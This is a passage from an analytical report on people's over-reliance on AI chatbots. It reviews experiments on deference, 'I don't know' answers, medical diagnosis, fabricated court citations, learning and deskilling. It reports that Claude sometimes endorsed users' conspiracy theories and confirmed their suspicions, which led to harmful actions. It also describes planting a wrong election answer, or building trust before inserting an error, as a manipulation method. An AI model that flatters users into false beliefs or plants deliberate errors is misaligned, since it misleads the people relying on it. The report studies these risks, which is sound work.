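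That extreme case shows the basic argument for deference. A person who cannot tell good answers from bad ones in a field does best to follow whichever source is right more often, as most people do with doctors and train timetables. Shaw and Nave accept this and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Checking also takes time. If an answer is right with probability p, a check catches a share d of the errors, and each error costs an amount L, then checking an answer saves (1 − p) × d × L on average. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, a check catches half of its errors, and an error costs $20. The check then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $20, or 50 cents, which is hardly worth ten minutes of reading an airline's terms and conditions. If the error would cost $2,000, the same check saves $50 and is worth making for most people. Someone who accepts nearly every answer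 about small matters but checks those about large ones may therefore be using a chatbot sensibly, even if their rate of over-reliance is high.

The calculations above assume that errors are accidental, but an operator could also introduce them deliberately. Suppose the operator of a chatbot that is right 99 per cent of the time changes its answer to one question in a thousand, the one about a candidate in a local election. By the formula, a user's overall accuracy falls by about 0.04 percentage points, which nobody would notice. On the altered question, p is zero, so the formula gives an accuracy of 31.5 per cent, however good the chatbot is on other questions.

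The real figure might be even lower, because the other 999 answers have given users good reason to trust the AI. Average accuracy does not protect users when someone else chooses which answers are wrong. Even if every user follows a sound policy, all of them can still be exposed to the same planted answer.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

Critical reasoning includes recognising when one does not know. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured it in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that a character named Monica drives in an Italian comedy. They could always decline to answer. The researchers looked for details that few online texts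 mention, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. In four of the experiments, participants saw wrong answers that the model had produced earlier.

The table gives the results for participants who had no money at stake. The researchers did not report correct answers for the first two experiments.

| Experiment | How the AI advice arrived | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
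|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request, prerecorded | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request, prerecorded | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | On request, prerecorded | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The drop in "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 per cent is the largest of the five experiments. The smallest was in Experiment 2, where the researchers also asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged guessing. But "I don't know" answers almost disappeared in every experiment. Across the last three experiments combined, correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent. In Experiment 2, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

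In Experiment 3, AI advice led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined to answer, and to some they would otherwise have got right. People without AI declined to answer 32 per cent of the questions, got 28 per cent right and therefore got 40 per cent wrong. People with AI declined 2 per cent, got 11 per cent right and got 87 per cent wrong.

Reading an answer probably caused the effect that Marcoccia and colleagues attribute to "merely having access" to AI. Participants in Experiments 2 and 3 asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, so those experiments did not quite test access alone. Experiment 4, in which nobody had to ask for advice, is consistent with this explanation.

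These results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The model was almost always wrong, so accuracy had to fall if people followed it. Accuracy would have risen if they had followed a model that gave correct answers about the films. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading commercial models in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. The scoring also favoured generic guesses. Graders accepted "a car" for the vehicle and "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle, so people could earn a point by using common sense, while someone who copied the model's specific "Fiat 500" presumably earned nothing. The fall from 27 to 9 per cent shows what happens when the AI fails, but it is weak evidence of how often people with a chatbot end up wrong.

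The disappearance of "I don't know" is harder to dismiss, because participants could not see that the questions had been picked to defeat the model. They would probably have stopped saying it even if the advice had been right, although nobody has tested this. Since they could not see how the questions were picked, it is also not clear that they were unreasonable. The researchers argue that the drop cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to expect beforehand. Someone whose own chatbot is right nine times in ten has a fair reason to pass on its answer about a football shirt, particularly when there is no penalty for a mistake. Even in the groups where a mistake cost 10 cents, people with AI declined no more than 8 per cent of the questions.

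The finding fits Kidd and Birhane's point about people who are unsure, since these participants went from having no answer to being confident in a wrong one. But people have no convictions about film trivia to defend, so the experiments do not show that a chatbot could displace a political or religious belief.

### Conversations with Claude

Outside the laboratory, nobody deliberately makes the chatbot give wrong answers, so researchers have to look for signs of harm in what people type. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale study of this kind, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two outside colleagues carried out the study. To protect privacy, they had one AI model filter out irrelevant conversations and another rate the rest.

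They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment". A conversation might distort a user's picture of reality, lead them to hand over their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. For each kind, the model first rated the potential for harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. If it was moderate or severe, the model then checked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

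Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three at that level, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The model detected signs of actual distortion in 0.048 per cent. In one group of cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements as a result. In another 0.018 per cent, users acted against their own values, often by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

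About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Users seldom pushed back. Usually, they brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. Claude rarely fabricated anything outright.

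Sharma and colleagues' 0.048 per cent and Shaw and Nave's 80 per cent have different denominators, so the gap between them does not show that the laboratory result is greatly exaggerated. Shaw and Nave divide by the number of wrong answers that people consulted, whereas Sharma and colleagues divide by all conversations, most of which probably contained nothing seriously false. Suppose 48 users in 100,000 conversations came to believe something badly wrong. If 60 of those conversations contained a serious falsehood, 80 per cent of the users who met one believed it. If 5,000 contained one, only about 1 per cent of those users believed it. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many conversations contained a serious falsehood, so their study cannot give a rate of over-reliance.

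It also misses the ordinary case, in which a customer reads a wrong refund rule, believes it and closes the window, leaving no sign of having been misled. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. The ratings are also approximate. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts one rating of "moderate" and another of "severe" as agreement.

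The study does establish that visible and serious cases were rare as a share of use in one company's chatbot. Even so, the researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort reality.

### Physicians

Researchers can measure this better in medicine, because they can give doctors cases with known diagnoses. Medicine also provides the clearest sign that people can fail to benefit from good advice. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had 50 American physicians work through up to six difficult cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference works, and the other half could use only the reference works. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored both the quality of the reasoning and the final diagnosis.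 The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Some doctors probably ignored good advice from GPT-4, but the trial does not give a rate for this under-reliance. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it each full case with a carefully refined prompt. The doctors typed their own questions and may never have seen the answers that scored 92 per cent, in which case they did not reject them.

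Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans and asked them for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats, and the researchers left GPT-4's own errors in place.

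When GPT-4 was right, the radiologists' diagnosis matched it 75 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the format and whether its explanation was also right. When it was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation matched it 25 to 31 per cent of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning matched it 30 per cent of the time. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses agreed with the wrong one at the top 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

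So experts rejected most wrong advice in two of the three formats, a much better record than that of the people solving puzzles. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because Shaw and Nave's wrong answers were designed to mislead and GPT-4's were not. Each group of experts also saw only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and not all on the same cases, because GPT-4's accuracy varied with the format. Doctors may have accepted more errors from the list partly because those errors were more plausible. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch mistakes, but their figures show an advantage only over the list, not over the diagnosis alone.

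Other trials show that trained and experienced doctors can still accept wrong answers from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. About 70 per cent did. Those whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice. Because the trial had no group without access to AI, it cannot show whether the errors made doctors perform worse than they would have on their own or only deprived them of the benefit of good advice.

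*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the rating they were shown was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent and 46 per cent correctly.

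The product was fictional and unrelated to chatbots, and as the review points out, the figures do not carry over directly to medical practice. The design is still instructive because a patient manipulator could use much the same method, being reliable until people trust the system and then planting an error.

Evidence from real clinics, by contrast, weakly suggests that doctors do not just copy a chatbot's answers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output.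 It does count against wholesale copying, but copied and independent notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions that the doctors would have reached anyway. The comparison also does not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

### Fabricated citations in court

The most public examples of over-reliance come from lawyers. In August 2025 a federal judge in Arizona sanctioned a lawyer over a brief in a dispute about Social Security benefits. Cronkite News (2025) reports that 12 of the 19 cases cited in the brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", and that the judge found signs of AI-generated errors. Three of the cases did not exist, though their citations looked authentic because they included case numbers and the initials of real judges. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found the problem in minutes.

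Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes the well-known *Mata v. Avianca* ruling of June 2023 against lawyers who had used ChatGPT. The company Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Most of the remaining American cases presumably involve people who represented themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, ethics opinions and training courses.

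These cases show more convincingly than any laboratory experiment that people sometimes accept AI output without checking it, even when they have a professional duty to check, an easy way to do so and a reputation to lose. But the database cannot be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many lawyers received a false citation and deleted it. The rise in cases since 2024 may be due as much to wider use of AI and more suspicious judges as to any increase in carelessness.

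Specialised legal research tools still make errors, even when they look up documents before answering. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found false or misleading output from such tools at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. How many of these errors reach a judge also depends on how many of them lawyers catch.

The records are skewed in two further ways. Charlotin's database doesn't include lawyers who ignore a correct chatbot answer and lose the case, so it can't show under-reliance. Citation errors are also among the easiest to expose, because the other side has a reason to look citations up. Someone who gets a wrong refund rule or a slanted account of a candidate usually has no opponent checking it.

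## Whether reliance on AI weakens critical reasoning

A person can follow a chatbot's wrong answer without becoming worse at reasoning. Amnesty International, however, argues that accepting chatbots' answers inhibits the critical faculties themselves. This conflates three claims: that people think less while they use AI, that they learn less from a task when AI helps with it, and that they later reason worse without it. The first two can be true even if the third is false. Someone who crosses an unfamiliar city with satellite navigation may ignore the road signs and be unable to repeat the route the next day, yet still read a map as well as before.

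All three claims concern cognitive offloading, which means handing mental tasks to an aid. Worries about it are much older than chatbots. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) place generative AI among the technologies that have raised such worries, starting with writing, to which Socrates objected. They also recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when a machine takes over routine work, a human must still handle the exceptions, which are the hardest cases, with less practice. Researchers call the loss of an existing skill through lack of use deskilling.

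### The test that each claim needs

To show that people think less while using AI, researchers have to randomly assign people to do the same task with or without it, and observe their thinking as well as the result. The result alone can mislead because, as Lee and colleagues point out, someone who uses a chatbot's text unchanged may have examined it carefully first. To show that people learn less, researchers have to take the AI away afterwards and test everyone on the same material. To test whether people reason worse, researchers should give them a different kind of problem days or months later and compare the results with an earlier test of the same people.

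The earlier test matters because a person can fall behind others without losing any skill. For example, pupils might score 50 per cent in algebra in September, then 70 after a term of practising on their own or 58 after a term of practising with a chatbot. With the chatbot they would improve by 12 points less, but they would still be better at algebra than they were in September. Only a score below 50 would mean that they had lost skill, and that skill would be in algebra, which is much narrower than critical reasoning.

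### Thinking during the task

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically, and whether six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating quality, had taken more or less effort than without AI. They reported thinking critically in 59 per cent of the tasks and, depending on the activity, using less effort in 55 to 79 per cent of cases.

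In the survey's best-known result, each extra point in participants' confidence that AI could do the particular task, rated from 1 to 5, was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of reporting it at one level would have a 43 per cent chance at the next. Participants were more likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the output. General trust in generative AI, by contrast, had no detectable link with reported critical thinking once the statistical model accounted for these ratings.

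Task difficulty may explain that link, since easy tasks inspire confidence in AI and also need little thought. One participant, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, called it "a simple task" for which critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". The statistical model accounted for the broad type of task but not its difficulty, and Lee and colleagues write that their analysis does not establish causation. Working conditions also played a part. A sales representative with a daily quota reported having little time to think about the results.

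Reports of reduced effort are ambiguous too. People who report less effort may have done the same thinking with better support, left the thinking to the chatbot, or assumed that the thinking was easier because the task was. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants made this last mistake. Some of the effort also shifted to evaluation, which participants said took more effort than usual in 16 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent or less for each of the other activities. One lawyer had to spend time verifying the laws that ChatGPT supplied because it tended to invent them.

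An experiment by Stadler and colleagues offers firmer evidence of cause. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, who reviewed research on AI in education in November 2026, consider it rigorous. In the experiment, 91 German university students researched a scientific topic for 20 minutes with either ChatGPT or Google and then wrote recommendations. The ChatGPT users had a lighter mental load, but their reasoning and arguments were weaker. Google is also an aid, so the gap between using ChatGPT and working with no aid could be larger or smaller.

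### Learning from the task

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and learning. It followed nearly a thousand high school students in Türkiye who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group could use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another could use GPT Tutor, which drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third practised without AI.

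GPT Base raised practice grades by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. But on a later test without the chatbots, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. These percentages are relative, so if the group without AI had averaged 60 points out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, GPT Tutor users did about as well on the later test as students who had practised alone. Their practice grades were therefore a very poor guide to what they had learned.

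Bastani and colleagues attribute the result to students using GPT-4 as a "crutch". Students who let the chatbot solve the practice problems got less practice in the mathematics that the exam covered. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani worried that people who lean on AI "won't actually build those fundamental skills". Failing to build a skill is a real loss, but it is different from losing an ability they already had.

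Differences in time spent may explain part of such results. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Barcaui in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or conventional materials. The ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and showed a weaker understanding of the subject on a surprise test 45 days later. Students who work for little more than half as long would probably remember less whatever tool they used, and whether saving the time was worthwhile depends partly on what they did with the extra 2.6 hours.

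The ten-year analysis of an adaptive tutoring program, in which study time fell after ChatGPT's release, supports the same conclusion on a much larger scale. The researchers compared written problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to the written problems fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. A student who used to get 80 per cent right would, with that change, get 75 per cent. A general decline in students' effort should have affected both kinds of problem, so ChatGPT is a likely cause, although the comparison does not show which students used it.

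Walker and colleagues' review also shows how thin the evidence is. By the end of June 2026, only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the rest are descriptive studies or reviews, but many of the experiments also fell short. Of the 868 papers added in the last nine months of that period, 201 had a randomised or comparable design, and 32 met the standard. An AI model did the first round of screening, so the team may have missed some sound studies.

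### Tutoring, explanation and late help

AI had benefits in many of those 52 studies. In Walker and colleagues' reading, it is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than those who use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay. Those with AI knew more about the topic than those with traditional resources, both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who used AI mainly to draft the essay wrote better essays with it, but lost this advantage when they later wrote without it. This last comparison is exploratory, because the students chose how to use the AI.

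In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The trial covered 1,423 pupils, and scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Google took part in the research, and the lessons also included pair work and class discussion, so the chatbot may not account for all of the gain. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more.

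In a trial by Kao and colleagues, 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders did inquiry exercises. Those who got Socratic questions and feedback from ChatGPT's study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates or did no extra activity. The trial was small, but it is a counterexample to the idea that chatbots weaken critical thinking however people use them.

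Tutoring often achieves less than this. In the largest school trial of an AI tutor in the review, Oreopoulos and colleagues studied 6,997 pupils in 20 American schools. The tutor slowed the pupils' practice and did not improve their overall learning on a delayed test. Hints are also not always better than answers. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, and those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation later did better than those who first got encouragement and hints. This result might be compatible with Bastani's, because these students received feedback on tasks they had to submit themselves, whereas GPT Base users could ask for a solution before trying anything.

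If so, people should benefit from thinking first and consulting the chatbot later. The trials support this only inconsistently. Singh and colleagues had 97 graduate students write hints for debugging computer code, and let some of them see AI hints only after submitting their own. The delay improved the hints but made no significant difference to scores on a later test. Rotter and colleagues used an algorithm to decide when students in Spain could consult a chatbot during reading tasks. Those students scored higher than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot. In a German trial by Fischer and colleagues, 334 university students studied economics for 25 minutes. Those who had to wait ten minutes for the chatbot did worse than those who could use it from the start, but both groups did better than students who had only a textbook.

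Students are also poor judges of which method works for them. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts using a chatbot, notes, or both. Pupils understood and remembered the texts better when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used the chatbot alone. Yet they preferred the chatbot and considered it more helpful. People who are learning less may therefore not notice, making them less likely to correct the habit themselves.

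### Surveys of thinking habits

None of these trials tested whether people carry worse habits of thought into other parts of life. *PAUSE* cites a 2024 paper that proposes such a process, named "AI-Chatbot-Induced Cognitive Atrophy", in which habitual uncritical acceptance gradually weakens judgement. This is almost exactly the link in Amnesty International's argument, but the proposal alone is not evidence that the process occurs.

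Some of the evidence comes from surveys. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who used generative AI more routinely in their coursework reported less reflection (coefficient −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why things work (−0.21), on a scale where 0 means no association and −1 a perfect inverse one. The researchers raise the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students delegate work, become less able to do it themselves and so delegate more. Both this study and Michael Gerlich's much-discussed 2025 article on AI tools, cognitive offloading and critical thinking rest on correlations.

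The rival explanation is that people who think less critically use AI more. Suppose 30 of 100 students who enjoy puzzling things out use a chatbot every day, compared with 70 of 100 students who do not enjoy it. Among the daily users, 70 per cent do not enjoy puzzling things out, compared with 30 per cent of the other students. A survey would find a strong link between AI use and shallow thinking, even though AI had not changed how any of the students think.

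Data from a single survey cannot easily separate the two explanations. In the simplest case, with one standardized measure of AI use and one of reflection, a model in which use lowers reflection and a model in which reflection lowers use have the same coefficient, which is the correlation between the two measures. Choudhuri and colleagues' model is more elaborate, but the students answered all the questions in one sitting, and the researchers used theory to decide which variables to treat as causes and which as effects. They acknowledge that they report associations and that other factors may be at work. Their model accounted for enthusiasm for technology, tolerance of risk and confidence with computers, but they had no measure of how reflective the students were before they began using AI.

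They also found that the associations were about equally strong in students with more and less experience of generative AI, and concluded that experience offers no protection. The same finding seems to conflict with the idea that damage accumulates, since the link should then be stronger in people who had relied on AI for longer. A sample of 299 students is too small to make either inference secure. Causation could also run in both directions at once, as the debt cycle requires. Shaw and Nave's experiments give the rival explanation some support, because people who enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to accept the chatbot's errors.

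### Brain recordings during essay writing

In the essay-writing study that Amnesty International cites, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned participants to write with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT group's brain recordings showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. According to Walker and colleagues, 83 per cent of the ChatGPT group could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11 per cent of the other participants.

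Most of this evidence concerns what happens during the task. People have less reason to remember sentences they didn't compose, and weaker brain connectivity while ChatGPT does some of the composing doesn't necessarily mean they have lost any ability. It could equally occur when someone delegates efficiently, as it presumably would in a manager who signs a letter that an assistant has drafted.

The claim of a lingering effect comes from a final session in which the researchers switched the conditions. People who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it and remained less engaged. But only 18 people took part in that session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes, and some of them switched in the opposite direction, so the group that lost ChatGPT was even smaller. This group had also had less practice writing unaided in the laboratory than people who had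 done so from the start, so a difference could reflect a lack of practice instead of a weakened brain. In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that some of its results should be interpreted more conservatively.

### Performance after the help ends

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on earlier evidence, which they considered largely correlational (Gerlich) or limited to small samples (Kosmyna). They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. Randomly chosen participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and solution beforehand, so a participant could just type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning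 and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

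The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 opening problems, but people with AI could solve them by copying. The exclusions removed 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a short unaided pretest. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

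Giving up explains only part of the result, although Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence. Of the problems they attempted, people who had lost the AI solved about 71 per cent in the first experiment, against 83 per cent for the others. In the third, the figures were about 83 and 90 per cent. Reading comprehension is the closest of these tasks to critical reasoning, since readers have to work out what a text does and does not support.

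In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 89 per cent for people who reported not using the AI. These results do not establish that copying answers is harmful or that hints are safe, because participants chose how to use the AI. The non-users worked without help, as the comparison group did, but solved more problems than that group, which solved 77 per cent. AI use cannot explain that difference, so the non-users were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the pretest found no significant difference between the groups. The same self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who copied answers and people who asked for hints.

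Because participants were randomly assigned, the overall effect is probably real, but it could have several causes. The comparison group had practised more, having just solved a series of similar problems alone. The others had lost a tool without warning, which may have annoyed them. Participants also earned the same however many problems they solved. Liu and colleagues also suggest that after seeing AI finish problems in seconds, people may feel that ordinary effort takes unreasonably long.

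These explanations imply different results the next day. Annoyance should fade quickly, and a changed sense of how long work ought to take might fade too, unless daily use keeps renewing it. The effect of missed practice would last until the person practised. Because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, they could not tell a momentary effect from a lasting one. They acknowledge this and call for studies that follow people over many sessions.

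### Deskilling among endoscopists

The most direct evidence on whether reliance on AI weakens a skill people already have comes from medicine and involves a different kind of AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which the doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors' clinics had introduced software that recognises adenomas on the video image. The software does not converse with the doctor or explain its results, so it differs from a chatbot in most of the ways that matter for persuasion.

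Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher.

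Inexperience cannot explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, but the study compares two periods, not randomly chosen groups of doctors, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the results surprised him and speculated that over-reliance was partly responsible. Even if it was, the doctors did not necessarily lose skill. Doctors who are used to AI help may look less carefully without it, which could endanger patients, but they could perhaps recover once they readjusted.

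Other evidence on AI-assisted colonoscopy is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a "reassuring signal". Spotting growths on a screen also depends mainly on perception and vigilance. The Polish result makes it plausible that experts can lose some of their skill within months of getting an AI assistant, but it is weak evidence about how chatbot users weigh arguments.

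### What is established for each claim

It is fairly well established that people often put less thought into a task while AI does part of it, although much of the evidence is self-reported. This claim is also the most relevant to manipulation, which can succeed during even a momentary lapse.

Good experiments show that people can learn less when a chatbot does work they would otherwise have practised, and others show that people can learn more when it explains things or asks them questions. The effect depends on what the person would have done instead. A voter who asks a chatbot to summarise a party's manifesto may learn less than if they had read it, but more than if they had never opened it.

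The evidence for the claim that people later reason worse covers only the minutes after AI help ends. None of these studies followed chatbot users for months and then tested how well they judged unfamiliar arguments without AI. Amnesty International's phrase "an inhibition of critical faculties" is therefore defensible if it means a temporary effect, but Amnesty's warning that these faculties could atrophy remains a hypothesis.

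## What makes people check AI answers

People who could spot a wrong answer often don't look for one. As the earlier calculation showed, a check is worth making only if the expected harm from the errors it would catch outweighs the effort. A measure can therefore encourage checking by making mistakes more consequential, by making checks easier or more effective, or by reminding users that the answer may be wrong. Consistent with this, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

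Greater suspicion of AI answers is not in itself an improvement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as avoiding both over-reliance and under-reliance, so an intervention should reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. Many trials report only over-reliance.

### Money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third study, about half of the participants received feedback, along with 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they solved. The money and feedback reduced over-reliance from 80 to 58 per cent and under-reliance from 12 to 8 per cent, so these participants were better at telling good advice from bad.

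Some of the improvement came from working harder on the puzzles themselves. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64 per cent of those with money and feedback got it right, compared with 42 per cent of the others. When the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, the success rates were 46 and 31 per cent. These rates were lower than those without the chatbot by about 19 points in the motivated group and 12 in the other. The difference between those drops could be chance, but the results provide no evidence that motivation protected people from the chatbot's wrong answers.

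The study cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Feedback may have mattered more, because it showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong. A customer who gets a wrong refund rule from a chatbot may not learn of the error for weeks, if ever.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested financial incentives without feedback. In three of their film experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with AI, the share of "I don't know" answers rose with these incentives from 1 to 2 per cent in Experiment 2, from 2 to 8 per cent in Experiment 3 and from 1 to 7 per cent in Experiment 4. The rise in Experiment 2 could easily be chance. In the last two experiments, participants received a reminder of the stakes at every question. The share of correct answers also rose, from 7–11 per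 cent to 14–17 per cent, and people who had to request advice did so less often.

These participants still answered far too often. In Experiment 3, those with AI advice and money at stake got 16 per cent of the questions right and 76 per cent wrong, losing about 6 cents per question. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. The experiments provide little evidence about under-reliance, because the advice was almost never right.

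### Answering first or waiting

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt quick acceptance and make people think before they go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to do this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at plates of food and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates but keep a similar flavour. Some saw an AI suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make a decision before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it.

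Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent when people identified the ingredient to replace. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be chance. On questions the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time with no AI, 8 per cent when they simply saw its suggestion, and 27 per cent with forcing. Forcing therefore prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

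The researchers did not measure under-reliance, but their figures suggest that it rose. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people with and without forcing picked the right ingredient about equally often (57 and 56 per cent). If forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The benefits were also uneven. Over-reliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

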